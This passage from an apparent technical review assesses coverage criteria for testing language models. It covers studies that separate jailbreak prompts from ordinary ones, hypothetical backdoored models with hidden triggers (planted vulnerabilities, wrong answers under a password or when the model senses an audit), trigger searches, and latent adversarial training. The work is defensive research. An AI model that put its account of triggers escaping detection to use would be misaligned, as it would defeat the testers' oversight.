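The abstract's figure of 4.56 percent is the difference in percentage points between the last row and the first (20.45 minus 15.89). That is a relative increase of 29 percent in the number of failures. The introduction gives the gain as 3.35 percent, which matches none of the paper's tables. Neuron coverage on its own added only 15 failures.

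For translation and summarization, the researchers measured the fall in BLEU, a score for how closely an output matches a reference text. Random mutation lowered BLEU by 7.11 percent, while using the three criteria together lowered it by 10.65 percent but took more than two hours longer.

Two things weaken the case for coverage here. First, at its own success rate, random mutation would need about 2,870 more texts to reach 2,045 failures. It could do this in the same 265 seconds by producing and checking 11 texts a second, which seems feasible for the smaller classifiers. Second, random mutation seems to have altered only the original texts, whereas the guided fuzzer could alter the same text repeatedly. A text with five changes is more likely to confuse a model than a text with one, and is also more likely to have lost its original meaning. Using three criteria lets a text qualify more easily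 for further changes, so repeated mutation could explain why the combination did best.

Xie and colleagues included a better control, a fuzzer that decided at random which mutated prompts to keep. They compared it with fuzzers guided by nine new criteria:

- Four describe the numbers that each attention head outputs, by their mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided they are) and kurtosis (how much they run to extremes). Each measure's range is divided into sections.
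- Three count neurons that pass a threshold on at least one generated token, pass it on more than a set number of tokens, or rank among the most active in their layer on at least one token.
- Two divide the model's uncertainty into sections, using the entropy and the likelihood of its predictions.

They tested LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Vicuna, and defined a fault as an untrue or toxic answer, as judged by other language models. Across four datasets, the guided fuzzers had an average success rate of 76 percent on LLaMA2-7B, compared with 57 percent for the baselines. On Vicuna, the rates were 49 and 43 percent. For one set of factual questions on LLaMA2-7B, the fuzzer that kept prompts at random reached 60 percent, and the one guided by the any-token threshold criterion reached 86 percent.

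This large gap is more convincing than the gain in the previous study because the control is better. But the fuzzers could delete words and swap their positions, and a wrong answer to a question scrambled this way isn't much of a fault. Ren and colleagues ruled out swaps because exchanging two words can change what a sentence means, as when "the dog bit the man" becomes "the man bit the dog".

The any-token criterion guided the search best in most comparisons, which is also odd because it was the closest to saturation and so left the fuzzer little new coverage to gain. In a separate experiment, 1,000 prompts derived from a single category of question covered 91 percent of LLaMA2-7B's neurons under this criterion, and prompts from all categories covered 99.6 percent.

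### Ordinary prompts and jailbreak prompts

Zhou and colleagues tested whether jailbreak prompts affect coverage. They used four models, from OPT-125M to Gemma-2-27B, and began with 1,500 ordinary prompts. They then added either 500 paraphrases of ordinary prompts, 500 plainly harmful requests that safety-trained models tend to refuse, or 500 jailbreak prompts. The table shows the relative rise in neuron coverage in the attention layers.

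| Model | Paraphrases | Harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 1.9% | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.2% | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Pythia-12B | 4.8% | 7.5% | 24.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.7% | 3.4% | 10.1% |

Jailbreak prompts raised coverage most in every model. The pattern was weaker in the feed-forward layers, where jailbreak prompts raised Llama-2's coverage no more than harmful requests did. Each model also needed a different activation threshold, from 0.1 for OPT to 50 for Gemma.

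Zhou and colleagues interpret the differences as a sign that jailbreak prompts activate neurons linked to abnormal behavior. Yet the largest rise was in Pythia, which has no safety training to bypass. They acknowledge that in such models, the unusual templates and instructions in the attack prompts may be responsible. The same could be true of the other two models. Adding 500 harmless prompts in equally unusual formats would have tested this.

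They then trained a classifier to tell ordinary prompts from jailbreak prompts using only the number of active neurons in each attention layer, which for OPT-125M meant 12 numbers per prompt. Its average accuracy was 95.2 percent on OPT, 93.9 on Llama-2 and 91.7 on Pythia, and the headline figure of 93.61 percent is the mean of the three. It also recognized 77 to 100 percent of attacks from three sources outside its training data, a good result for so few inputs.

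As a detector of known kinds of attack, this could be useful. It doesn't show that coverage finds unknown faults, for three reasons:

1. The classifier learned from 2,500 labeled examples of each kind of prompt. A tester looking for an unknown fault has no such examples.
2. The labels came from the dataset each prompt belonged to, not from what the model did with it. A jailbreak prompt that the model refused would still count as an attack. The classifier was most accurate on OPT, which, like Pythia, has no safety training.
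3. Any consistent difference between two groups is enough to separate them. If most attacks use elaborate role-play and most ordinary prompts are short instructions, a classifier can succeed by detecting role-play.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) show how serious the third problem can be. They trained classifiers on hidden states to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. On Llama-3.1-70B, the classifiers were more than 99 percent accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but recognized at most 17 percent of the harmful requests in two other collections. Classifiers that counted words and short phrases, without using hidden states, did almost as well on those same datasets.

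To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content in the requests but kept the wording around it, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". With Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier correctly accepted only 21 percent of the harmless versions of one dataset. When they rephrased these requests, the figure rose to 96 percent. The classifier had mostly learned the typical phrasing of harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues' different kind of classifier performed much better on unfamiliar attacks, but they didn't check whether it relied on similar cues.

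Applying Ren and colleagues' control to jailbreak prompts would test coverage more fairly. Researchers could take many prompts built from one template, separate those that worked from those the model refused, and compare how much coverage each group adds. If the successful prompts added clearly more, coverage would reflect the model's failure and not just the template.

Zhou and colleagues also report that, in a small preliminary experiment, choosing rewritten attack prompts by coverage yielded more successful attacks than choosing them at random.

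### Small and old models

All the models in these coverage studies are small and old compared with those of late 2026. Ren and colleagues tested models from 2018 to 2023 with between 12 million and 7 billion parameters. The largest model in any of the four studies is Gemma-2-27B, with 27 billion. Wang and colleagues used models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they studied classifiers, not coverage.

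Ren and colleagues argue that model size matters little, because the criteria performed about equally well on BERT, T5 and LLaMA. In the first diversity experiment, they gave the expected ranking in 8, 9 and 9 of 11 settings. But the models also differ in architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. It also provides little evidence about models far larger than 7 billion parameters, or about models trained to reason at length before answering, which produce many more tokens per prompt.

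Larger models are hard to study partly because of the storage and computation required. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the hidden states for 8,000 prompts. They ruled out k-multisection and boundary coverage because finding each neuron's range would mean running all the training data through the model. Ren and colleagues could use these criteria because they had fine-tuned their models on specific tasks with much smaller training sets. Another obstacle is that outside researchers can't read the activations of a model whose developer keeps its weights private.

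Both teams suggest measuring only part of the model. Zhou and colleagues got their clearest results from attention layers at a single token, and Ren and colleagues recommend looking for representative subsets of a model's internal activity. *Neurons in Large Language Models* found that larger models have more specialized neurons, which might make it easier to choose which parts to measure. *RACC* (2026) proposes counting only the internal representations most relevant to safety.

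## Covering concepts instead of neurons

If a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, as the work on superposition suggests, a concept may correspond to a direction in the hidden state instead of to one neuron. A direction is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Coverage criteria can then count directions instead of neurons, if someone can find suitable directions.

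*RACC* (representation-aware coverage criteria) takes 64 directions from a small set of harmful prompts, while sparse autoencoders learn tens of thousands of directions from ordinary text.

### How RACC works

RACC starts with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, balanced across categories such as violence and harassment.

1. Run the model on the calibration prompts and record each one's hidden state, h(x), at a middle layer.
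2. Calculate the average of these hidden states, μ₀, and subtract it from each one.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the prompts differ most. The first direction, v₁, has the greatest spread. Each later one has the greatest remaining spread at right angles to those before it. Keep the first 64.
4. Score every test prompt x on each direction j:

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ₀)

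The method does this for four middle layers and averages the resulting coverage.

Since all the calibration prompts are harmful, the directions reflect how harmful prompts differ from one another, not what separates them from harmless ones. The researchers read the prompts that scored highest on five of the directions and labeled those directions deception, harassment, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The two prompts shown for violence, "How to make a crossbow at home?" and "How to make a spear at home?", share a sentence pattern as well as a topic, so the direction may partly represent the phrasing. Wang and colleagues found that classifiers trained on hidden states had relied on phrasing in this way.

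Six criteria turn the scores into coverage. Let n be the number of directions and T the test suite. Three of the criteria treat each direction separately:

- Safety feature coverage is the share of directions on which some test scores above a threshold, set at 5:

SFC(T) = |{j : fⱼ(x) > 5 for at least one x in T}| / n

- Top-k feature coverage is the share of directions that rank among a test's k highest at least once, with k = 2.
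- Feature intensity coverage divides each direction's range into ten bins and reports the share that the tests reach.

The other three look at combinations, two of them by sorting the calibration prompts into 32 clusters with similar scores:

- Semantic cluster coverage is the share of clusters whose center is the nearest one for at least one test.
- Pairwise concept coverage is the share of pairs of directions on which a single test scores above 2.5 on both:

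PCC(T) = |{(i, j) : i < j, fᵢ(x) > 2.5 and fⱼ(x) > 2.5 for at least one x in T}| / (n(n − 1)/2)

- Cluster boundary coverage is the share of clusters with a test that is nearest to their center but more than 8 away from it:

CBC(T) = |{m : center m is nearest to some x in T, at a distance above 8}| / 32

For a small example, suppose hidden states have two numbers, μ₀ is (1, 2), and the directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6).

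| Prompt | Hidden state | After subtracting μ₀ | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 7) | (5, 5) | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| B | (9, −2) | (8, −4) | 1.6 | 8.8 |

Together the prompts cover both directions, so safety feature coverage is 2/2. Pairwise coverage is 0/1, because neither prompt scores above 2.5 on both.

Once the calibration set is fixed, adding tests can't lower any of these scores, and the order of the tests doesn't matter. Each score also has a maximum of 100 percent, which NLC lacks. But fixed thresholds cause the same problem here as they do for neurons. On the Qwen model, the starting suites already had 99 to 100 percent safety feature coverage and full pairwise coverage, so later tests could barely raise these two scores.

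### Adding harmless, repeated and harmful prompts

The researchers tested the roughly 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 on two collections of harmful requests, SorryBench and ORBench-Toxic. They started with a suite of plain requests, then added one of four kinds of prompt, in equal numbers. They predicted that successful jailbreak prompts would raise coverage most, followed by more requests from the same collection, and that paraphrases and benign instructions would add almost nothing.

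The table shows the relative increase, averaged over the three models. The neuron figures are also averaged over five older criteria, and the RACC figures over RACC's six criteria.

| Added prompts | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, ORBench | RACC, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreak prompts | 9.60% | 7.67% | 12.89% | 17.89% |
| More harmful requests | 8.75% | 5.82% | 7.90% | 11.02% |
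| Paraphrases | 7.77% | 1.74% | 21.65% | 6.74% |
| Benign instructions | 21.56% | 0.76% | 43.26% | 2.68% |

RACC's best result is in the last row, where benign instructions raised the neuron average more than anything else did but barely changed RACC's average. When the researchers replaced some of the harmful requests with benign ones instead of adding them, RACC's average fell by 4.90 and 9.57 percent on the two collections, while the neuron average rose by 16.76 and 30.35 percent.

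The neuron criteria measure general variety, whereas RACC is meant to measure variety among harmful requests. An instruction about cooking probably does exercise parts of a model that requests for weapons don't, so the neuron criteria aren't necessarily wrong. But the neuron average also includes some poor measures. Neuron coverage was already at 99 percent or more, so it could hardly rise. On Qwen and SorryBench, the number of top-k patterns rose by exactly 25 percent whichever kind of prompt the researchers added, which suggests that it reflected only the number of prompts.

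RACC is less effective at filtering out repetition. On ORBench, paraphrases raised its average by more than half as much as new requests did, and they raised top-k feature coverage slightly more than new requests did (15.36 against 15.19 percent). Harmless prompts can also raise coverage. Among the ORBench requests, "Can you explain your approach to protecting user data from hackers?" added the most to pairwise coverage on Vicuna.

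Another experiment compared suites of 100 prompts drawn from two, five or ten categories of harm. RACC's average was 21 percent higher with five categories than with two, and 52 percent higher with ten. The neuron average was 4 percent lower with five categories than with two, and 1 percent higher with ten. Because the suites were the same size, this is good evidence that RACC responds to variety in the kinds of harm. It would be most useful for unlabeled prompts, where a tester can't count the categories.

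### The jailbreak prediction often fails

The averages in the table hide large differences between models. On Vicuna and SorryBench, four of the six criteria rose less with jailbreak prompts than with ordinary harmful requests:

| Criterion | More harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | 9.51% | 4.59% |
| Top-k feature coverage | 6.60% | 6.52% |
| Feature intensity coverage | 5.07% | 3.73% |
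| Semantic cluster coverage | 3.57% | 5.36% |
| Pairwise concept coverage | 12.71% | 10.43% |
| Cluster boundary coverage | 8.26% | 15.16% |

The two columns average 7.62 and 7.63 percent, effectively a tie. The researchers repeated this comparison while checking other settings, and the result under their default settings changed each time. Jailbreak prompts scored higher than ordinary requests in the experiments on calibration size (10.20 to 5.76 percent) and the number of directions (7.94 to 7.65 percent). In the experiment on thresholds, the six printed gains average 4.53 percent for jailbreak prompts and 7.51 percent for ordinary requests.

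In *RACC*'s tables, the gain from jailbreak prompts was larger than the gain from ordinary requests in one of 24 combinations of criterion, setting and collection, equal in two and smaller in 21. These results contradict the paper's statement that, for the three single-direction criteria, the gain from jailbreak prompts "consistently and substantially exceeds" the others at every threshold tried.

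RACC seems able to separate harmful prompts from benign ones, but there is little evidence that it reliably separates successful attacks from requests in general. It may be unreasonable to expect it to, because a jailbreak prompt can succeed through one well-chosen phrase, without combining harms in an unusual way.

### Using RACC to order tests

Testers often have more candidate prompts than they can run or review. The researchers built pools in which half the prompts were paraphrases or benign instructions, grouped them into batches, and ranked the batches by how much each would add to coverage. Halfway through the ranking on SorryBench, 75 percent of the prompts selected by RACC's three single-direction criteria were useful, compared with 25 percent of those selected by the neuron criteria. On ORBench, the figures were 66 and 38 percent.

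A random order would give about 50 percent, so the neuron criteria did worse than random by favoring benign prompts. RACC also beats random order, but by less than it beats the neuron criteria.

In a second task, 70 percent of the prompts in each pool were failed attacks. After half the batches, RACC had selected 110 to 115 successful attacks on average, depending on which of its criteria the researchers combined, while the neuron criteria had selected 89. RACC's selections also covered 37 or 38 of SorryBench's 44 categories, compared with 33 for the neuron criteria. These gains are useful for choosing among existing prompts, which is a different task from finding failures that no existing prompt reveals.

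### Only harms that someone has listed

RACC's directions come from harms that its users already know about. The researchers calibrated it on two categories of harm and scored suites of 100 prompts, each with two categories. Coverage was 10 percent lower when only one category matched the calibration set and 25 percent lower when neither did. The researchers presented this as a strength, and it does confirm that RACC measures what it was calibrated on. But it also means that a suite full of attacks from a category outside the calibration set would score worse than one that repeats familiar harms.

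A team can add any new harm it learns about to the calibration set, and the set can be small. In the experiment on calibration size, jailbreak prompts scored higher than ordinary requests on average with 20 calibration prompts, but not with 10. This makes RACC practical for checking a test suite against a written safety policy, though it can't show whether the policy has left something out.

### Sparse autoencoders, step by step

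A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions, called features, without needing a list of harms. It rebuilds a model's hidden states by combining a few features at a time.

1. Researchers run the language model on a large body of text and record the hidden state h of each token at one layer.
2. The SAE's encoder calculates an activation for every feature: z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc). The function σ sets most of them to zero. In the common TopK version, it keeps only the k largest.
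3. The decoder multiplies each remaining activation by its feature's direction and adds up the results: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.
4. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt hidden state. Some versions add a penalty for using many features.
5. Another language model reads the texts on which each feature is most active and writes a label for it.

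Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For the hidden state (3.2, 4.1), an encoder that only projects onto these directions gives 3.2, 4.1 and 5.2. If the SAE keeps only the largest, it uses one feature to rebuild both numbers as 5.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16), with a small error of (0.08, −0.06).

Real dictionaries are much larger. One published SAE for Llama 3.1 8B has about 65,000 features. Each feature can serve as a coverage unit, and the label of an uncovered feature gives the tester some idea of what the tests are missing.

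*Less is Enough* (2026), which uses features to generate varied data, defines coverage as the share of a reference dataset's task-relevant features that at least one generated sample activates. This definition is close to statement coverage.

### What benchmarks leave out

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, applied SAE features to standard tests of language models. For feature c and test item i, they average the feature's activation over the item's tokens. Call this average s(c, i). The coverage of feature c in benchmark b is

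χ(b, c) = Σᵢ s(c, i) / (the average of Σᵢ s(c′, i) over all features c′)

A score of 1 means that the benchmark activates the feature as much as it activates the average feature. A feature counts as missing from a group of benchmarks if its average score across them is practically zero.

This describes what a benchmark emphasizes, but it isn't a coverage criterion in the sense defined earlier, because adding tests can lower a feature's score. Suppose the features for law, code and sport have total activations of 2, 0 and 4. Their average is 2, so law's score is 1. Adding an item that activates only the sport feature, with an activation of 6, raises the average to 4 and lowers law's score to 0.5, even though the benchmark still contains the same law questions.

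Bohacek and colleagues analyzed ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and bias with Llama 3.1 8B. A few features received most of the activation, including one for English Premier League football. Nine of the benchmarks each missed at least 30 percent of the feature dictionary. All ten missed the same 314 features, including "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements".

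Some low coverage is expected, because a mathematics test doesn't need to cover concepts such as football. When the researchers asked a language model which features were relevant to each benchmark, it selected between 4.9 and 34.5 percent of them. Some gaps among the relevant features are still surprising. For example, AGI Eval, a set of exam questions, missed "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". The study seems to have measured features on the benchmark questions and not on the model's answers, which may partly explain why so many of the missing features describe things an assistant does while answering.

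Combinations of features produced the most convincing examples. The researchers used another model, Qwen3-4B, to analyze MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. The features for "Cuba" and "invasions or military conflict" almost never occurred together, and the same was true of the features for the Middle East and historical events. A keyword search and a manual check confirmed that the test has no questions on the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab Spring. Because the features have readable labels, a person can write the missing questions.

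### From features to weaknesses

Bohacek and colleagues also use features to look for things a model does badly. If m(i) is the model's score on item i, from 0 to 1, its performance on feature c in a benchmark is

Σᵢ m(i) · s(c, i) / Σᵢ s(c, i)

A model's performance on a feature is its average score, with each item weighted by how strongly it activates the feature. Suppose a feature's activations on three questions are 4, 1 and 0, and the model gets only the first one wrong. Its ordinary accuracy is 67 percent, but its performance on the feature is (0 + 1 + 0)/5, or 20 percent.

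Llama's lowest-scoring features included ones for politely rejecting inappropriate requests, formatting dates and checking palindromes. Bohacek and colleagues warn that a low score may only mean that a feature tends to appear in difficult questions. A feature's activation also doesn't show that the feature caused the error.

The researchers tested one suspected weakness directly. Qwen3-4B had a low score on the feature labeled "Foreign languages, names", so they wrote a logic problem about two people and ran it ten times without names and ten times with the people named Omar and Mahmoud. The model answered correctly eight times without the names and three times with them.

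This is the right kind of follow-up because it changes the input and observes the behavior. But with only ten runs of each version, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. The experiment also had no version with common English names, which might have caused the same trouble.

### Another training run gives another dictionary

Unlike the lines of a program, the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) depend on how it was trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared between runs. The authors recommend treating features as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not as a complete list of the features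 the model really uses.

The same tests could get a different coverage score and a different list of gaps with another SAE that is just as good. Coverage can also change with dictionary size, because a larger dictionary may split one broad feature into several narrow ones. A suite that covered one unit out of one may then cover two out of five.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues offer a partial defense in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75 percent of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

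GPT-2's predictions also depended more on the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features from the rebuilt hidden states worsened next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. As a group, they occupied roughly the same region of the hidden-state space in every run, but each SAE divided that region differently.

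A tester could therefore count only the stable features, which should make scores more repeatable. The researchers built new SAEs mainly from such features and got almost the same reconstruction quality. However, safety tests that ignore unstable features could miss failures that depend on an odd string or an unusual format, because unstable features tend to represent those kinds of detail.

Bohacek and colleagues make a more modest defense. When they repeated their analysis with an SAE for a different model, Gemma 2 2B, they found similar broad themes, although the individual features didn't match. This similarity is enough to suggest topics for new questions, but not to justify reporting a coverage figure for a suite, such as 83 percent.

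### Features that miss their own concept

A feature can have a clear label and still fail to activate on many texts that fit the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model texts that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. On average, 92 to 94 percent of the new texts activated the feature in SAEs with 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 85 to 87 percent in SAEs with a million features.

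Some features did much worse than average. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts and 23 to a fifth or fewer. The generated texts don't seem to be the cause. Human judges rated 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave 83 percent of real examples the same rating. The study also excluded rare features and those that depend on longer passages, which together made up 79 percent of the sample in the largest SAEs.

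Absorption is one known reason a feature can stay inactive when its concept is present. A feature for mathematics may stay inactive on an algebra problem because a narrower algebra feature activates instead. A coverage report could then list mathematics as untested even though the test suite is full of algebra problems.

Missed cases matter less for coverage than for a safety monitor, which has to catch every harmful request. A unit counts as covered after a single activation. If misses are independent, two suitable texts will both fail to activate a feature that responds to 86 percent of such texts only 2 percent of the time. For a feature that responds to 20 percent, five suitable texts will all fail to activate it 33 percent of the time. But absorption makes the misses systematic, so adding more algebra problems wouldn't help. Before writing new tests for a reported gap, a tester should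 search the suite for examples by ordinary means, as Bohacek and colleagues did with MMLU.

### What a label leaves out

SAE labels describe the texts on which a feature is active, which may not match what the feature does inside the model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied this in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* by steering the model, adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state while the model generates text. One feature in a small Qwen model was labelled "AI self-disclaimer", for statements by the model that it is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5 percent of answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer.

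When the researchers strengthened the feature, the disclaimers did not become more common. At a moderate strength, the model instead spoke like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. At twice that strength, the disclaimers disappeared. If a test suite covered this feature, a tester would know that the suite contained texts of a certain kind, but not that it had exercised a mechanism for producing disclaimers.

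The researchers also found that features can compensate for one another. The model's recipes and car-repair instructions stayed intact when any one of three features was suppressed, but some contained placeholder text when all three were. A strict automatic check found placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers pushed the hidden state equally far in random directions. Counting features one at a time can therefore miss the effects of combinations, as can counting neurons.

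Steering this strong puts the model into states that ordinary prompts may never produce, so it doesn't establish what a feature does in normal use. Someone who only wants to find missing topics may not need a causal label. Bohacek and colleagues take this position, using activations to sort test items by concept and the benchmark's own scoring to judge ability. The objection is more serious for anyone who wants coverage to show which of a model's mechanisms the tests have exercised.

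### The part that no feature explains

An SAE rebuilds a hidden state only approximately. The difference, h − ĥ, isn't assigned to any feature, so a coverage score based on features doesn't measure it. The error was tiny in the two-number example, but a real SAE must represent thousands of numbers with perhaps 64 active features.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, by Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), compared SAE features in image models with human annotations of birds and everyday objects. Even when combined in small groups, the features matched the annotations much less well than simple classifiers trained on the model's full output. The model's output therefore contained information about the annotated attributes that the SAEs did not isolate as features.

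Using a larger dictionary did not reliably solve the problem. Klotz and colleagues edited pictures to change one attribute at a time, such as a bird's breast from solid to spotted, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off. With TopK SAEs on bird pictures, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, but past a certain size their features responded to the edits much less reliably. Other types of SAE declined less or not at all. The researchers recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but the largest they tested had 4,096 features, so the best size for a language model could be very different.

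Bohacek and colleagues accept that their method can't detect a gap in a concept that the SAE doesn't represent, and expect better SAEs to reduce the problem. In the meantime, testers could record the SAE's reconstruction error on each test and look more closely at inputs where it is large. They would also need some tests chosen without using the features, since the coverage report would not show a gap for a fault that depends on what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

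## Can internal activations guide red-teaming?

Red-teaming shows how a model behaved on the prompts that were tested. A complete explanation of how the model works would also apply to untested prompts, but none exists for any large language model. Coverage might offer something in between, because a red team that searches for prompts with unfamiliar activations would record which parts of the model its tests reach as well as how the model behaves.

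Two teams that were working toward complete explanations have since changed their priorities. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey reported that Anthropic's team had made a similar change and now favors research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

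Lindsey's reasons also explain why testers want to look inside models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, testers will learn less about each new generation of models from outputs and written reasoning.

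### The argument and its premises

The case for guiding red-teaming by activations rests on four premises:

1. When a prompt produces something new in the chosen units, such as neurons or features, the model is also computing something new that matters for its behavior.
2. A search can reach new internal states with realistic prompts.
3. The testers recognize misbehavior when a prompt produces it.
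4. The units that remain uncovered put a limit on what the tests could have missed.

How many of these premises must hold, and how strictly, depends on what the coverage is used for. Guiding a search requires only the first three, and they need only hold roughly. If one in ten new activation patterns leads to new behavior, the search may still beat random guessing, and testing the other nine only wastes time.

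Comparing two existing test suites doesn't require the second premise, because the prompts already exist, but the first must hold quite reliably. In a search, testers can check each lead by running the model and reading its answer. When they compare suites by coverage, no such step corrects a misleading score.

To argue that testing was sufficient, we need all four premises and the converse of the first, that every new computation that matters appears as a new unit. The argument does not hold if even one kind of failure does not show up in the units.

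The evidence for the first premise is mixed. *RACC*, for example, distinguished harmful prompts from benign ones, but did not reliably distinguish successful attacks from requests in general. Readable features aren't sufficient evidence either. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and other tools can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan found regions that predicted social emotions.

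Their warning suggests a simple control, which is to calculate the same coverage score on a copy of the model with random weights. If the test suites rank in the same order on both models, the score reflects differences between the texts and not anything the model has learned.

### A model with a rare trigger

Suppose a coding assistant writes secure code but adds a vulnerability when the prompt contains a certain trigger. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a red team that runs 100,000 ordinary prompts has about a 10 percent chance of including it. Whether feature coverage would improve those odds depends on how the dictionary of features represents the trigger.

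In the best case, the trigger has its own feature. If the trigger is the name of a rare plant and no test mentions the plant, the coverage report lists the feature as never active. The tester then has to find it among many other inactive features. In the study by Bohacek and colleagues, nine of ten benchmarks each missed at least 30 percent of the features. In a dictionary of 65,000 features, 30 percent would be 19,500, and writing five prompts for each would take 97,500 prompts. The red team ran about that many before, but the new prompts would almost certainly include the plant if the feature's label is accurate.

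A secret password is less likely to have its own feature than a trigger such as a year, a company or a topic. A sparse autoencoder learns from the text its developers run through the model, and a password that an attacker invented probably doesn't occur in that text.

The trigger could also be a combination of common features. Suppose the assistant adds the vulnerability only when a prompt is in French, concerns a bank and asks for Python code. Any large test suite will contain prompts with each of these features, so the coverage report shows no gap even if no prompt has all three. Covering every pair of features could still miss the fault, as with the false alarm that needed three neurons at once, and covering every group of three would mean covering about 46 trillion groups for a dictionary of 65,000 features.

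Finally, the dictionary may have no feature for the trigger. The coverage report then looks the same whether or not the tests include the trigger. An unusually large reconstruction error might draw attention to a prompt that happened to contain it, but wouldn't help anyone write that prompt.

A coverage-guided search is therefore promising when the trigger has its own feature. But the fourth premise is false when the trigger is a conjunction of features or is missing from the dictionary, and a tester who sees full coverage can't distinguish a model with such a trigger from a safe one.

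### Searching for prompts that activate a feature

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, tested how well existing methods can find prompts that activate a chosen feature or reveal a planted trigger. One method, evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), repeatedly replaces single tokens in a prompt, using gradients to estimate which replacements will help. It looks for a prompt t that maximizes

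f(t) + (λ/n) · Σ log pᵢ

Here f(t) is the target, such as a feature's activation, and pᵢ is the probability a language model assigns to the i-th of the prompt's n tokens. A larger λ favors more natural text.

The results for features support the second premise, with some reservations. Graham and colleagues compared prompts for 205 features of Gemma and Llama models, using only prompts about as predictable as human writing. EPO's prompts activated the feature more strongly than GPT-4o's did in 97 percent of cases, and more strongly than the best examples from a large collection of text in 95 percent.

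However, the researchers left out features active on fewer than 0.001 percent of tokens, and those features are the ones a coverage-guided search would most need to reach. EPO also found some odd shortcuts. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, it had to make "rash" a more likely description of the plan, so it inserted a nearly meaningless sentence about shingles and fever, which suggested the medical sense of the word.

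Planted triggers were much harder to find. Graham and colleagues trained three Gemma models to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contained a password, and had the search maximize the probability of wrong answers. EPO found the one-token password "flower" in 5.1 percent of cases, but never found "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". Changing one token at a time doesn't work if the output stays the same until the whole password is in place.

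Activations could help most in searching for a password that a model has stored. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token passwords. If the model's activations changed noticeably after each correct token, a search could find the tokens one at a time in at most 150,000 tries. Coverage helps fuzzers for ordinary programs in the same way. Whether a language model's activations change this way probably depends on how the model has stored the password.

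Another model gave wrong answers when the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. When EPO targeted the model's outputs, it never produced a prompt that resembled the trigger. Graham and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes hidden states as input, to detect the trigger, and had EPO target the probe's direction instead. The resulting prompts were much closer to the trigger and produced wrong answers nearly 100 percent of the time.

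The search method was the same, so a good internal target clearly made a large difference. But the researchers had trained the probe on examples of the trigger, and a tester who has such examples already knows what to look for. A coverage criterion would have to provide an equally good target without those examples.

### Changing the activations directly

A developer can also skip the search for prompts and alter the hidden states directly. In latent adversarial training, the developer looks for changes to the hidden states that make the model misbehave, then trains the model to behave well despite them. Casper, Schulze and colleagues took the method from a 2018 study of image networks in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). They thank Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger for 2019 posts on the idea, which Hubinger called relaxed adversarial training.

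Let f be the part of the model that turns an input x into a hidden state, and g the part that turns the hidden state into an output. If y is the desired answer, training solves

min over the weights of Σ [ max over δ of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner step finds the change δ that does the most damage without exceeding the size limit ε. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model gives the desired answer anyway.

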